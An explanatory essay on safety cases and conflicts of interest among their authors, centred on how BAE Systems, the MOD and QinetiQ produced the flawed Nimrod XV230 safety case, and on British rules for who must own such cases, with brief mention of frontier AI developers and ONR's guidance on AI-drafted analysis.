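# Who Should Write the Safety Case? Contractors, Developers and Conflicts of Interest

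## Safety cases and the interests of those who write them

A safety case is an organized argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose and in a particular setting are acceptably low. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, military aircraft and, more recently, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence. A decision usually depends on the case, such as whether to build a plant or put an aircraft into service. The organization that writes the case often stands to lose money or miss a deadline if the decision goes against it, so people disagree about who should write the case and who should check it.

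Safety cases developed in Britain. According to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, safety law before 1974 was mostly a patchwork of rules for particular industries. Officials added rules after accidents, each prescribing a fixed remedy for a known risk, but technology changed faster than the rules did. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals instead and left employers to work out how to meet them. Nuclear operators already had to produce safety cases under a 1965 act, and offshore operators had to do so from 1992, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform had killed 167 people. An inspector enforcing a fixed rule could measure a guardrail and compare it with the regulation, but an inspector reviewing a safety case has to judge an argument that a plant is safe, made by the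 company that profits from it. It is hard to say whether this prevents accidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) wants a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" (*Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024). Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) look for a trail that leads from claims through arguments to evidence. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) defines a claim as a statement that can be shown to be true or false, evidence as a set of facts, and an argument as the reasons why those facts support the claim.

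Suppose a school writes a safety case for its main staircase. The claim is that pupils can use the stairs safely on wet days. The argument is that pupils slip when water lies on smooth treads, but the caretaker mops the stairs after every break, so water seldom lies there for long, and grip strips keep shoes from slipping when it does. The evidence is a slip test on a wet tread, the mopping record and the school's accident book. A reader needs the argument to see how these documents support the claim, and needs the documents to avoid relying on the school's word alone. The scope is limited to pupils walking between lessons, so the case gives no assurance about 300 parents leaving a concert in the dark.

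The safety evidence for an aircraft or a reactor can run to thousands of documents, so authors also write a safety case report, which summarizes the argument and refers to the supporting documents. MOD expects the official who approves a case to want a concise summary, and a regulator to want far more technical detail.

### Hazards, ratings and ALARP

The water on the stairs is a hazard, meaning something that can cause harm. Risk is the likelihood of that harm together with its severity. A project records each hazard, its risk rating and its status in a hazard log. MOD's *Hazard Log* sets out as good practice that a hazard stays open until someone has confirmed that every control is in place, so if the mopping rota is only a plan, the wet stairs remain an open hazard. An unclassified hazard is one that nobody has yet given a risk rating. Staff should not delete entries, but they may close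 one as "out of scope" or "not considered credible" if they justify doing so.

Analysts usually rate a risk by placing it on a grid of severity against likelihood. The grid in MOD (2023), guidance for ordinary risk assessments, has five levels of each. For complex equipment, MOD (2018), an introduction to system safety, gives a sample matrix with four levels of severity, six of probability, and risk classes from A (the worst) to D. A catastrophic accident falls into class A if analysts judge its probability "occasional", B if "remote", and C if "improbable". Each class has its own level of authority for accepting the risk, and only exceptional circumstances can justify a class A risk. An analyst's choice between "occasional" and "remote" can therefore determine who must accept the risk. For rare accidents there may be little data to constrain that choice, and MOD warns readers to treat the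 numbers in safety studies as forecasts.

British law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), not to eliminate them. Under the test the Court of Appeal set in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not.

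Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors a precaution when the value of the harm it would prevent, B, is greater than its cost, C. ALARP requires the precaution unless C is greater than d × B, where d is a number above 1 that represents gross disproportion. HSE gives no formula for d, but allows it to be larger where the initial risk is larger. MOD reports that, for members of the public, HSE treats an added risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. The test matters most between these limits, where the duty holder (the person or organization legally responsible for the system's safety, usually its operator) has to show that the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the harm they would prevent. The duty holder would also pay for those precautions, so it has a reason to overestimate C and underestimate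 B.

### The parties

| Party | What it knows best | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, which designs or builds the system (for AI, the "developer") | How the design works and how its parts fail | To sell the system, deliver it on time and collect payment |
| Operator, which runs the system and exposes people to its risks | How crews and maintainers use it in practice | To keep it running at a bearable cost, without an accident |
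| Customer, which buys the system or the safety case | What it ordered, at what price and for what date | A system in service on schedule |
| Independent assessor, who examines the case from outside the author's team | Methods of analysis, and the usual faults in safety cases | A good name, and often more work from the same client |
| Regulator, which enforces the rules and may have to give permission | The law, and practice across the industry | Compliance, and no disaster that it could have prevented |

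One organization can fill several of these roles. An airline is both customer and operator, whereas in the British forces a project team buys an aircraft and a front-line command flies it. Customers also vary in skill. An "intelligent customer" knows enough to specify contracted work, supervise it and judge the result. The MOD both creates risks and regulates them. The Military Aviation Authority explains that the MOD therefore keeps its regulator organizationally separate, so that no one part of the ministry both prepares a safety argument and accepts it. The table omits passengers, crews and neighbors, who bear the physical risk, because they rarely write or check anything, although the MOD holds that service personnel must have a major say in how much risk they will tolerate.

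Those who know a system best also tend to have the most at stake in it. The firm that sold a school its grip strips knows how they perform in a test, and the school's caretaker knows that wet leaves clog them every November. Neither is neutral, but an outsider who was neutral would have to get this information from them.

### Conflicts of interest

An author or checker has a conflict of interest when they gain or lose depending on what the safety case concludes or how soon it is finished. The term describes their position and does not imply misconduct. A consultant on a fixed fee may not care what the safety case concludes and still have a conflict, because every extra week of analysis reduces their profit.

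Some authors with a conflict of interest conceal problems on purpose, as when an engineer knows that a pipe leaks and leaves it out of the safety case. Others judge sincerely but lean toward the convenient answer. An engineer with little evidence about the pipe might recall years of service without trouble and rate a leak as improbable. ONR calls the climate in which this happens a "good news culture", which can indicate an underlying assumption that the plant is safe. In such cases, experts usually judge that the claim holds and that no more work or spending is needed.

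An author who is hiding a fault and one who does not see it can look the same from outside. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose list of traps ONR reprints, describes an "apologetic" safety case, which admits that something does not quite work and then explains why that is acceptable, because redesign would be too expensive or politically difficult. Its author may or may not believe the explanation. The threat of punishment may deter someone who is hiding a fault, but it has little effect on someone who sees no fault to hide. That person needs a reader who tries to prove the argument wrong, and MOD asks for attempts at refutation throughout a system's life.

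### Who writes for whom

Some operators pay a consultant to write the safety case. The consultant has the time and technique to write it, but has to learn the system largely from its paperwork and has an interest in being hired again. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod and the 14 people aboard. He complained that defense project teams routinely sent this work to consultants who might never have seen the type of aircraft. He adds, in extracts that ONR reprints for its inspectors, that authors often wrote at great length to justify the invoice.

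In other cases a manufacturer writes the safety case for its customer, as BAE Systems did for the Nimrod with an MOD project team. This is still normal in British defense. The MOD says the contractor will often develop and maintain the case while a named official on the project keeps ownership of it, and it tells contractors not to write in isolation from users. A manufacturer in this position is judging its own design, and an unwelcome finding can mean redesign and late delivery, sometimes at the manufacturer's expense.

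An operator can also write its own case in-house. International nuclear standards, as ONR summarizes them, assign the safety assessment to the organization that runs the facility and then call for independent verification. In-house authors know the plant and will have to live with the consequences of what they write. This gives them a reason to be accurate but also a reason to be less candid, since a candid case may oblige their colleagues to run the plant within tighter limits or shut it down more often for inspection. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer argues for the safety of the design, the maintenance organization for the upkeep and the airline for the operation. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions, which air forces do not.

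Finally, one company may design a system, use it, sell it and write its safety case, as leading AI developers now do. Buhl and colleagues count the use of the developer's expertise and resources as an advantage of this arrangement. But it leaves no separate customer or operator, who in the other arrangements might have had reasons to question the design.

### Where an interest can act

Under any of these arrangements, an interest can influence a safety case at five points. ONR's list of common faults includes examples at each point. The list is based on inspectors' experience and has no counts. ONR does not attribute the faults to self-interest, and ignorance and haste also produce them.

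1. **Scope: what the case covers.** ONR traces some badly scoped cases to time pressure, and notes that such a case can be technically correct and still be the wrong one for the circumstances. The firm that sold the grip strips might cover the walk between lessons and leave out the fire drill.
2. **Effort: how much work the author does.** Analysis costs money. An author can save some by leaving hazards open, by calling on expert judgment where a test would be better, or by moving a problem into a plan for future action with no firm date. The thickness of the file is a poor guide, as Haddon-Cave's remark about invoices suggests.
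3. **Rating: how severe a risk the author assigns to a hazard.** Inspectors have met unrealistically low frequencies for unlikely events. On MOD's sample matrix, one step down in probability can be enough to take a catastrophic accident out of class A.
4. **Disclosure: what the author tells the people who decide.** ONR describes probability studies that look impressive but rest on unreliable data, with no warning in the summary. Kelly's version is a diagram which declares that every hazard is under acceptable control and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the position is less tidy.
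5. **Conclusion: whether the author finds the system safe enough.** MOD accepts "not safe enough" as a valid result and leaves the duty holder to decide whether to use the system anyway. Haddon-Cave found that cases written merely for compliance tended to give the answer that the customer or designer wanted.

A reviewer who reads only the finished report can challenge a rating or a conclusion. Gaps in scope and effort are harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what the report leaves out.

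Some argue that operators should write their own safety cases, because the people who run a system and answer for its accidents should have to convince themselves that it is safe. Others argue that the manufacturer should write the case, because the designer knows best how the system can fail. A third group expects any author to favor its own work, and relies on outsiders with the power to check the case or refuse to certify it.

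## How BAE Systems wrote the Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in midair. The crew turned toward Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded and all 14 people aboard died. About 18 months earlier, three organizations had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet: BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer; the MOD team that managed the fleet; and QinetiQ, a defense technology company acting as independent adviser.

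In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that preparing that safety case with proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss. The review was based in MOD buildings and used some MOD staff, but Hugh Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, considers its independence beyond doubt because of its conclusions and because it named the people at fault.

### A hot pipe in a dry bay

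The fire began at the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from one engine to another so the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to JPT's *Risk management*, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a compartment where fuel could pool. This compartment was the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace connected it to an extra air-conditioning unit, which drew hot air through the duct during flight, and in about 1989 the company fitted permanent air-to-air refueling equipment. Haddon-Cave's executive summary, which a training company reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls all three changes design flaws that played a crucial part in the loss.

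Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most probably came from an overflow during refueling. According to the Military Aviation Authority, fuel could leave a blow-off valve just ahead of the dry bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in again through joints and seals. He thought the second most likely source was a leaking coupling between fuel pipes inside the bay. The original RAF Board of Inquiry had considered the two equally likely. Haddon-Cave also rejected the coroner's conclusion about the fuel. In both main theories, the hot duct ignited the fuel.

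If the overflow theory is right, nothing on the aircraft broke, and the valve and the duct both worked as designed. The Military Aviation Authority says the RAF lost the aircraft "despite no technical failure". Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called the loss "a pure technical failure", but he did so to distinguish it from enemy fire. An engineer who tested the valve and the duct separately would have passed both. To find the danger, someone had to check which parts were next to each other and where spilled fuel would go. The Nimrod's hazard log listed the danger of fire from the duct as hazard H73.

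### The contract

The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the MOD office that looked after the fleet, commissioned the safety case. Group Captain George Baber led the team. The aircraft had been flying for some 30 years, so the analysts were examining old designs and could not influence new ones. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted by Pennington. It was already well under way when the MOD made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002.

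BAE Systems carried out Phases 1 and 2, in which its engineers analyzed hazards and rated risks. The MOD team dealt with the outstanding risks in the third phase. British Aerospace, which became BAE Systems in 1999, had introduced two of the three design flaws, so the company was partly examining its own earlier designs. Haddon-Cave held three of its managers primarily responsible for the company's failures: the chief airworthiness engineer, the task leader, and the manager for flight systems and avionics. They were among ten people he singled out at BAE Systems, the MOD and QinetiQ.

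On the MOD side, Baber's team had a relatively junior person manage the project and did not supervise them adequately. The team departed from its own safety management plan and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the work. QinetiQ acted as one anyway, without clarifying what the role required.

The team had many other things to do. The Review's chapter on the MOD, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes a logistics organization that aimed to cut its output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06 and began a program in 2002 to reduce manpower by 20 to 40%. Wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demand for Nimrods. A replacement aircraft was late, so the old fleet had to fly past its planned retirement date. Baber told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" when the MOD removed a tier of senior officers from the airworthiness chain above him.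 A former senior RAF officer recalled that people who wanted promotion had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets instead.

### What BAE Systems delivered

Haddon-Cave describes the company's two phases as poorly planned and managed, with rushed work and cut corners. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. These figures overlap because a hazard could be both open and unclassified, as H73 was. BAE Systems had neither finished analyzing H73 nor rated it.

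The safety case also made false statements about the dry bay, which the Military Aviation Authority's manual lists as a warning to later authors. It said that a fire detection and suppression system protected the bay. The bay had neither, and as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* points out, the crew could not get in to fight a fire. The safety case also said that the cross-feed duct carried hot air only while the engines were starting, but the duct was routinely used throughout flight. It relied on insulation to keep the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside them, but some sections had no insulation, and elsewhere the insulation had gaps or was in poor condition.

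The safety case estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours, and described the potential for leaks from fuel pipes as "improbable" on the basis of service data. The service data contradicted the estimate, showing about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight among operational aircraft by 2006. Suppose the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year. The estimate would then imply one leak in a century if it applied to the whole aircraft, or one a year if it applied to each coupling and each aircraft had 100 of them.

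The analysts missed the blow-off valve, although crews had seen it expel fuel during refueling. Fuel running along the fuselage had also been known to re-enter further back. Each of these errors made the bay look safer than it was. People who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected several of them, but operators at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, did not know that the safety case existed. People could read it in full only on a single computer terminal at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

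### The handover

BAE Systems handed over its work at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the MOD team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had properly completed the task and they could sign it off. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The company's written reports showed these gaps, however, so its silence at the meetings could mislead only people who had not read the reports carefully.

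The MOD team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully or check the work in any other way. The team's signatory, in the Review's words, "failed to check carefully and query what he was signing". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, where its staff asked no intelligent questions. It later signed off the work without having read any of the reports, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. A customer normally takes an independent adviser's signature to mean that a second set of engineers has examined the argument, so QinetiQ's signature gave the MOD team a reason for confidence even though no such examination had taken place.

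The safety case received a bronze award in the BAE Systems chairman's innovation scheme, according to an announcement quoted in a post in *Nimrod Information*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe. The announcement credited the company and the MOD team jointly.

### The MOD rates H73

After the sign-off, the MOD's project team took up the outstanding risks, including H73. It rated H73 "Tolerable", and the fleet kept flying with the hot duct in the bay. Haddon-Cave called the basis for the team's ratings "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". The team could no longer have believed that BAE Systems had dealt with every hazard, since it was deciding what to do about the remaining ones.

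Baber gave evidence about the assessment at the 2008 inquest. According to Army Technology, he told the coroner that his team and BAE Systems had made mistakes that stopped them identifying the fault, and that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". They had graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable", and he accepted that it should have been graded higher. On the MOD's later sample matrix, a grade one step higher would have put the risk in a worse class. A BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* dates the grading to a meeting in August 2004. Haddon-Cave places the MOD team's rating of H73 after the sign-off, so Baber may have been describing an earlier step.

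In November 2004, four months before the safety case was completed, the duct to the extra air-conditioning unit ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". It gave the team new evidence about the duct to use in rating H73, or good reason to reconsider the rating if it had already made one.

Later accounts often leave out the MOD's part. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software for certification, attributes the case to BAE Systems in consultation with QinetiQ. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), which proposes similar arguments for data-driven technology, says BAE Systems drew it up and attributes the failure partly to "organisational malaise among the producer of the safety case". JPT lists outsourcing and "pathetic work by the subcontractors" among the causes. A news report from the day the Review was published, preserved on News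 Sniffer as *Cost cuts blamed for Nimrod crash*, was more accurate and named the MOD, BAE Systems and QinetiQ.

The contractor left the rating for H73 blank, and the customer, which was responsible for the aircraft and was not selling anything, filled it in wrongly. Leaving out the customer's role makes H73 look like a hazard that an author with a conflict of interest played down. Haddon-Cave still recommended that the MOD bring safety cases in-house, but H73 on its own is awkward evidence for that proposal.

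### How far money explains it

The failures fall at all five points where an interest can influence a safety case, and at almost every point all three organizations contributed.

| Point | BAE Systems | MOD project team | QinetiQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Missed how crews used the duct and how the aircraft had aged | Did not ensure enough operator involvement | Never clarified its own role |
| Effort | Rushed the work and left many hazards unfinished | Delegated to a junior manager and read the reports carelessly | Read none of the reports |
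| Rating | Underestimated fuel leaks; left H73 unrated | Rated H73 "Tolerable" | Did not check how BAE Systems had rated risks |
| Disclosure | Hid the scale of the unfinished work | Was the customer, and did not ask | Did not advise its customer properly |
| Conclusion | Presented the task as complete | Signed it off | Signed it off |

Commercial interest best explains why BAE Systems did too little work on the hazards and did not tell its customer. A contractor on a fixed price pays for the engineers' time needed to close each hazard. If the customer had known that two hazards in five were still open, it would probably have demanded that BAE Systems finish them. The company withheld this deliberately, so the omission was not an honest oversight. This explanation depends on the terms of payment, because a contractor that charged by the hour would have earned more by closing every hazard.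 Its haste would need some other cause, such as a deadline or a shortage of engineers.

The false statements about the dry bay are harder to attribute to a financial motive. Checking them would have cost something, but a wrong claim about fire suppression was easy to expose, and BAE Systems had little to gain from making it. The company did have a reason to avoid criticising the bay, because a frank finding would have meant condemning its predecessor's designs. In his summary, Haddon-Cave blames the errors on a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, rather than on that motive. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork about something they already knew, and had little reason to inspect the bay.

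That assumption saved BAE Systems analysis and the MOD team trouble, and people can hold a sincere belief longer when none of them would benefit from testing it. But even an author with nothing at stake could have made the same mistake, because thirty years without this particular fire seemed like strong evidence. For part of that time, though, the aircraft had neither the extra air-conditioning unit nor the permanent refueling equipment.

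MOD staff chose the final rating of H73, so BAE Systems' fee cannot explain it. Those staff had different interests, because a severe rating might have grounded aircraft that commanders wanted over Afghanistan, or required spending on a fleet near the end of its life. The pressure that Haddon-Cave describes in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* mainly diverted staff's attention from the safety case. Baber and his colleague Wing Commander Michael Eagles were preoccupied with savings and reorganization and gave it too little time. Haddon-Cave thought this partly explained their personal failures but did not excuse them. On this account, institutional interest reduced the effort that went into the rating, even if nobody wanted a false answer.

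Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, questions even this milder account. Its *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* generally treats the Review as authoritative. But Haddon-Cave lists the imposition of "business" principles among the parallels between the loss of the Nimrod and that of the space shuttle *Columbia*, and Aerossurance comments that he does not justify this factor well.

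QinetiQ was a commercial firm and the MOD was its customer. Reading the reports would have taken paid staff time, and objecting might have annoyed the MOD, so a commercial motive could plausibly explain both QinetiQ's failure to read them and its agreement. Haddon-Cave's description, "fundamentally lax and compliant", fits a firm that was anxious to please and one that did not bother equally well. QinetiQ's signature is weak evidence of biased judgment, because it signed without reading the reports and so never judged the argument.

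Candor from BAE Systems could have helped save the aircraft only if the MOD team had also had the time, knowledge and suspicion to use what it was told. The team might have sent the work back, and a second attempt might have corrected the false statements. But when the team later dealt with H73 as an unfinished hazard, it still misjudged it.

Pennington, who chaired the public inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of *E. coli* in South Wales, found the Review's description familiar. The butcher responsible for the outbreak had a hazard plan for his own business. It contained untrue statements and physically impossible claims about how fast meat cooled, and it left out the processing of bought-in products, where errors caused the outbreak. The environmental health officers who inspected him did not notice these faults. The parallel suggests that a safety document can be bad without a defense contract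 or an outside author, but it does not rule out commercial interest as a cause, since the butcher was also running a business.

*DesCert* says instead that the Nimrod argument was too complicated. Its detail drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel and sources of ignition apart everywhere outside the combustion chamber. A shorter argument built around that requirement would have made the hot duct hard to overlook, whoever wrote it. Complexity does not excuse QinetiQ, which never opened the reports. *Ethical Assurance* makes the more general point that industries develop safety cases in such different ways that it is hard to tell which features of a case, or of the culture around it, affect safety. The Nimrod record has the same limitation, because the contractor, the customer and the adviser all failed at once. It does not show how a diligent customer would have dealt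 with a conflicted contractor, or how a candid contractor would have dealt with a careless customer.

### Apologies and objections

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, BAE Systems acknowledged "a number of failings" in how it had applied its internal processes and procedures between 2001 and 2004. It accepted full responsibility for them and apologized unreservedly. Haddon-Cave had gone further and accused the company of deliberately keeping its customer in the dark, which he said raised questions about its ethical culture. The defense secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologized on behalf of the MOD and the RAF on October 28, 2009, in *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review*.

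Some critics accept much of what Haddon-Cave found about the safety case but object to his history of the MOD. He traced the decline of its airworthiness management to a defense review in 1998 and the cuts that followed. The essay *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* traces it to a supply policy that a senior RAF office developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988, and accuses Haddon-Cave of disregarding audits that showed this. It also defends Baber, arguing that under the rules he should have inherited a continuous safety case task from his predecessors. He found none and, unlike them, commissioned one.

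Posts on PPRuNe make related complaints. *CHART and NART* points to a 1992 airworthiness report and a sharp fall in airworthiness spending in the 1990s. A post in *Haddon-Cave, Airworthiness, Sea King et al (merged)* describes a 1998 ruling by the MOD's procurement chief. The ruling allowed a project manager to declare a job complete and pay the contractor in full, even when Boscombe Down, the military aircraft test center, had advised that the aircraft was not functionally safe. If the post is right, then before BAE Systems began the Nimrod safety case, the MOD was already willing to pay a company for unsafe work and pay it again to finish the job. The post is a weak source for so serious a charge, but the charge is more relevant to contractors' incentives than the dispute over dates.

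Haddon-Cave's own chapter gives the critics some support. He quotes an airworthiness team that reported in July 1998 on low manning, declining experience and failing morale in the Nimrod force, drawing on surveys from the previous two years. Officials at the time dismissed its report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Most of the cuts Haddon-Cave blames came later, so they cannot have caused what the team had already seen. The design flaws are older still, the last dating from about 1989. Even under the airworthiness regime that Haddon-Cave thought healthier than its successor, staff had years to notice a hot pipe running through a bay where fuel could collect.

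## The view that operators should write their own safety cases

Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, made the best-known statement of this view. He wrote that the people who organize safety must be those "directly affected by the implications of failure". In passages quoted in the Military Aviation Authority's manual, he also described the safety case as "the means by which the operator demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities".

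On this view, the safety case is primarily for the operator and only secondarily for the regulator. A company that runs an oil platform decides every day whether to postpone a repair or keep producing with a fire pump out of service. It will decide better if its own managers have worked out which equipment the crew's lives depend on. If a consultant works this out for them, the company keeps the document, but much of the understanding leaves with the consultant. Cullen also wanted the safety case to be part of a continuing dialogue between operator and regulator, which is difficult if the operator has to rely on the consultant to answer questions.

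The school staircase is a small example of this. A consultant can rely on the rota and write that the caretaker mops the stairs after every break, but a caretaker who had to write that sentence would probably remember that nobody mops when he is off sick.

### What the Ladbroke Grove inquiry heard

In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people. Cullen led that inquiry too, and heard evidence about how railway companies produced their safety cases. Haddon-Cave included some of it in his 2017 speech to nuclear engineers. Mr. Brown, the Assistant Chief Inspector of Railways, told the inquiry that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". He said from personal experience that "it will not work" unless people do the work in-house and involve all parties. Brown also thought that management's safety messages often failed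 to reach all levels of staff because companies had not involved everybody in the process and had written documents that people could not understand or use.

In a report that Cullen had commissioned, the consultancy Entec argued that employees who helped to produce a safety case, rather than only hearing about it afterward, would feel that it was theirs and might be more committed to its arguments. Senior executives told the inquiry that the value of their employees' contributions had surprised them.

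Brown spoke from experience and did not compare cases written by different authors. Entec's description of what involvement "can bring" is reasonable, but Entec did not measure the effect. The executives' surprise is perhaps more informative, since it suggests that they had underrated what their staff knew. Better evidence may not exist, as Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulatory oversight, let alone that one kind of author writes better ones.

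### Haddon-Cave's charges against outsourcing

Haddon-Cave made 12 charges against military safety cases in general, and several concern outside authors. He said consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced paperwork "in back offices" for large fees. Long reports justified their invoices and had what he called a "thud factor". The format was so mechanical that some firms had secretaries prepare the cases. According to ONR, one BAE Systems employee who worked on the Nimrod safety case dismissed the paperwork as "bumpf".

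He added that such cases tended to give the answer that the customer or designer wanted. A project team that wants an aircraft in service has little reason to complain about a favorable conclusion. If it also lacks the time or skill to judge the argument, it may take a thick report as proof that the consultant earned the fee. The consultant then has an incentive to write a long report that nobody needs to act on. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, an article by the risk consultancy Risktec, quotes Haddon-Cave's worry that the customer comes to treat the safety case as a paper "vault" where risks can be deposited and forgotten.

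Haddon-Cave quoted Sir Clive Loader, the head of the RAF's Air Command, in support of involving operators. Loader wanted air and ground crews involved in any review of the Nimrod safety case because they knew most about how the aircraft flew in practice and had "the greatest personal interest" in its safety. Their lives are at stake, which gives them a strong reason to want an accurate assessment.

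Some of the 12 criticisms are not arguments against outsourcing, because in-house authors can also bury a catastrophic hazard among trivial ones, ignore an aircraft's age, or leave the finished document unused. The complaint about authors who had never seen the aircraft also does not fit the Nimrod very well, because BAE Systems was the successor to the company that built it. Its engineers lacked the narrower knowledge of how crews used the aircraft and what condition it was in by 2004.

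Haddon-Cave set out his remedy in Recommendations 22.1 to 22.5:

- 22.1: The MOD should keep safety cases, provided that it brings them in-house and slims them down. Each type of aircraft should have one concise case for its whole life, owned by the regulator and backed by a single risk register.
- 22.2: The MOD should rename them "Risk Cases", to make clear that they are about managing risk and do not assume safety.
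- 22.3: The regulator and the armed services should write and maintain the cases themselves, and take back those that industry was already writing or managing.
- 22.4: Front-line operators and maintainers should have a major role in this work.
- 22.5: The MOD should redraft its procedures so that cases are succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

Haddon-Cave and Cullen agree about consultants but disagree about who should own the safety case. Cullen wanted the operator to convince itself that its operations were safe, whereas Haddon-Cave's Recommendation 22.1 would give the case to the regulator, which would then have to judge its own case. The Military Aviation Authority did not adopt this, and gives ownership to whoever is responsible for the flying. The MOD did not adopt the ban on industry authors either, and it still uses the name "safety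 case".

### What the rules now require

Under the 2015 version of the offshore regulations that followed Cullen's report, the operator of a production platform or the owner of a mobile drilling rig must prepare a safety case. The installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted it. The company must also consult the workforce's safety representatives when it prepares or revises the case. It may pay a consultant to draft the text, but the legal duty stays with the company.

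In June 2026, ONR replaced its main guidance on safety cases for nuclear sites. Its announcement, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), describes a safety case as "written and owned by a dutyholder". The detailed rules do not rule out contractors, although that phrase would if taken literally. The standard license conditions require the license holder to "produce an adequate safety case" for any operation that may affect safety, and to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing such cases. *LC 14*, ONR's January 2026 guide for inspectors, acknowledges that license holders often use contractors or agency staff to produce or review safety cases. It says inspectors should find out where and how far a site does this, and how the site judges the contractors' competence before, during and after the work.

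An operator that buys a safety case must be able to use it. According to ONR's new guidance, *Safety cases*, an owner must understand the case, its assumptions and the operating limits that follow from it. The owner must also have the technical ability to set the scope of other people's work, understand the results and act on them, and must involve the case's users in preparing it. ONR says it has not fundamentally changed its standards, except by adding guidance on artificial intelligence. An operator that uses AI to draft the text, compile the arguments or carry out safety analysis must say where it has done so and check the results. The operator is therefore answerable for the AI's work, just as it is for a contractor's.

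ONR takes the same position in the consultation draft of its wider principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). A license holder cannot delegate the prime responsibility for safety, and it uses the safety case to demonstrate safety, in Cullen's words, "to itself".

The line between in-house staff and contractors is not always clear. In *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), the regulator ONR expects a license holder to keep enough knowledge of its plant's design and safety case within its own organization. ONR prefers the people with this knowledge to be direct employees, but it also accepts "embedded contractors", who work for another firm while following the site's training, procedures and culture. A license holder could therefore rely on other companies' employees both to draft its safety case and to understand it, although ONR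 expects it to justify the balance between contractors and its own staff.

Under Issue 3 of the manual from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, the official accountable for buying a military aircraft owns its safety case at first. When the aircraft enters service, ownership passes to the operating duty holder, who answers for the risk to life from flying it. The handover must leave time for any further testing needed to judge that risk. An organization that test-flies the aircraft owns a separate case for those flights. Two organizations that fly the same type for different purposes also need separate cases, although they can share much of the evidence.

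Under these rules, a contractor can own a safety case if it flies the aircraft. For example, a company that test-flies military aircraft after maintenance has to own a case for those flights, through a manager accountable for them. The principle is that the organization whose activity creates the risk should own the case, whether or not it is a private firm. The MOD's general guidance also allows a contractor to draft a case without owning it, but the Authority then considers it essential that the intended operators have enough influence over the operating context, the hazards and the argument.

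### What operators do not know, and what they want

An operator may know that a valve leaks on cold mornings without knowing why the designer chose that valve or how much pressure it can take. Someone who writes a safety case without the manufacturer's help has to guess at such things or test for them. ONR expects a company applying for a nuclear license to plan how to transfer expert knowledge of the design from the plant's supplier. It also expects the license holder to maintain a "design authority", a group of its own people who understand the design well enough to keep it safe through later changes. Maintaining this expertise is expensive, and a small operator may struggle to recruit the engineers.

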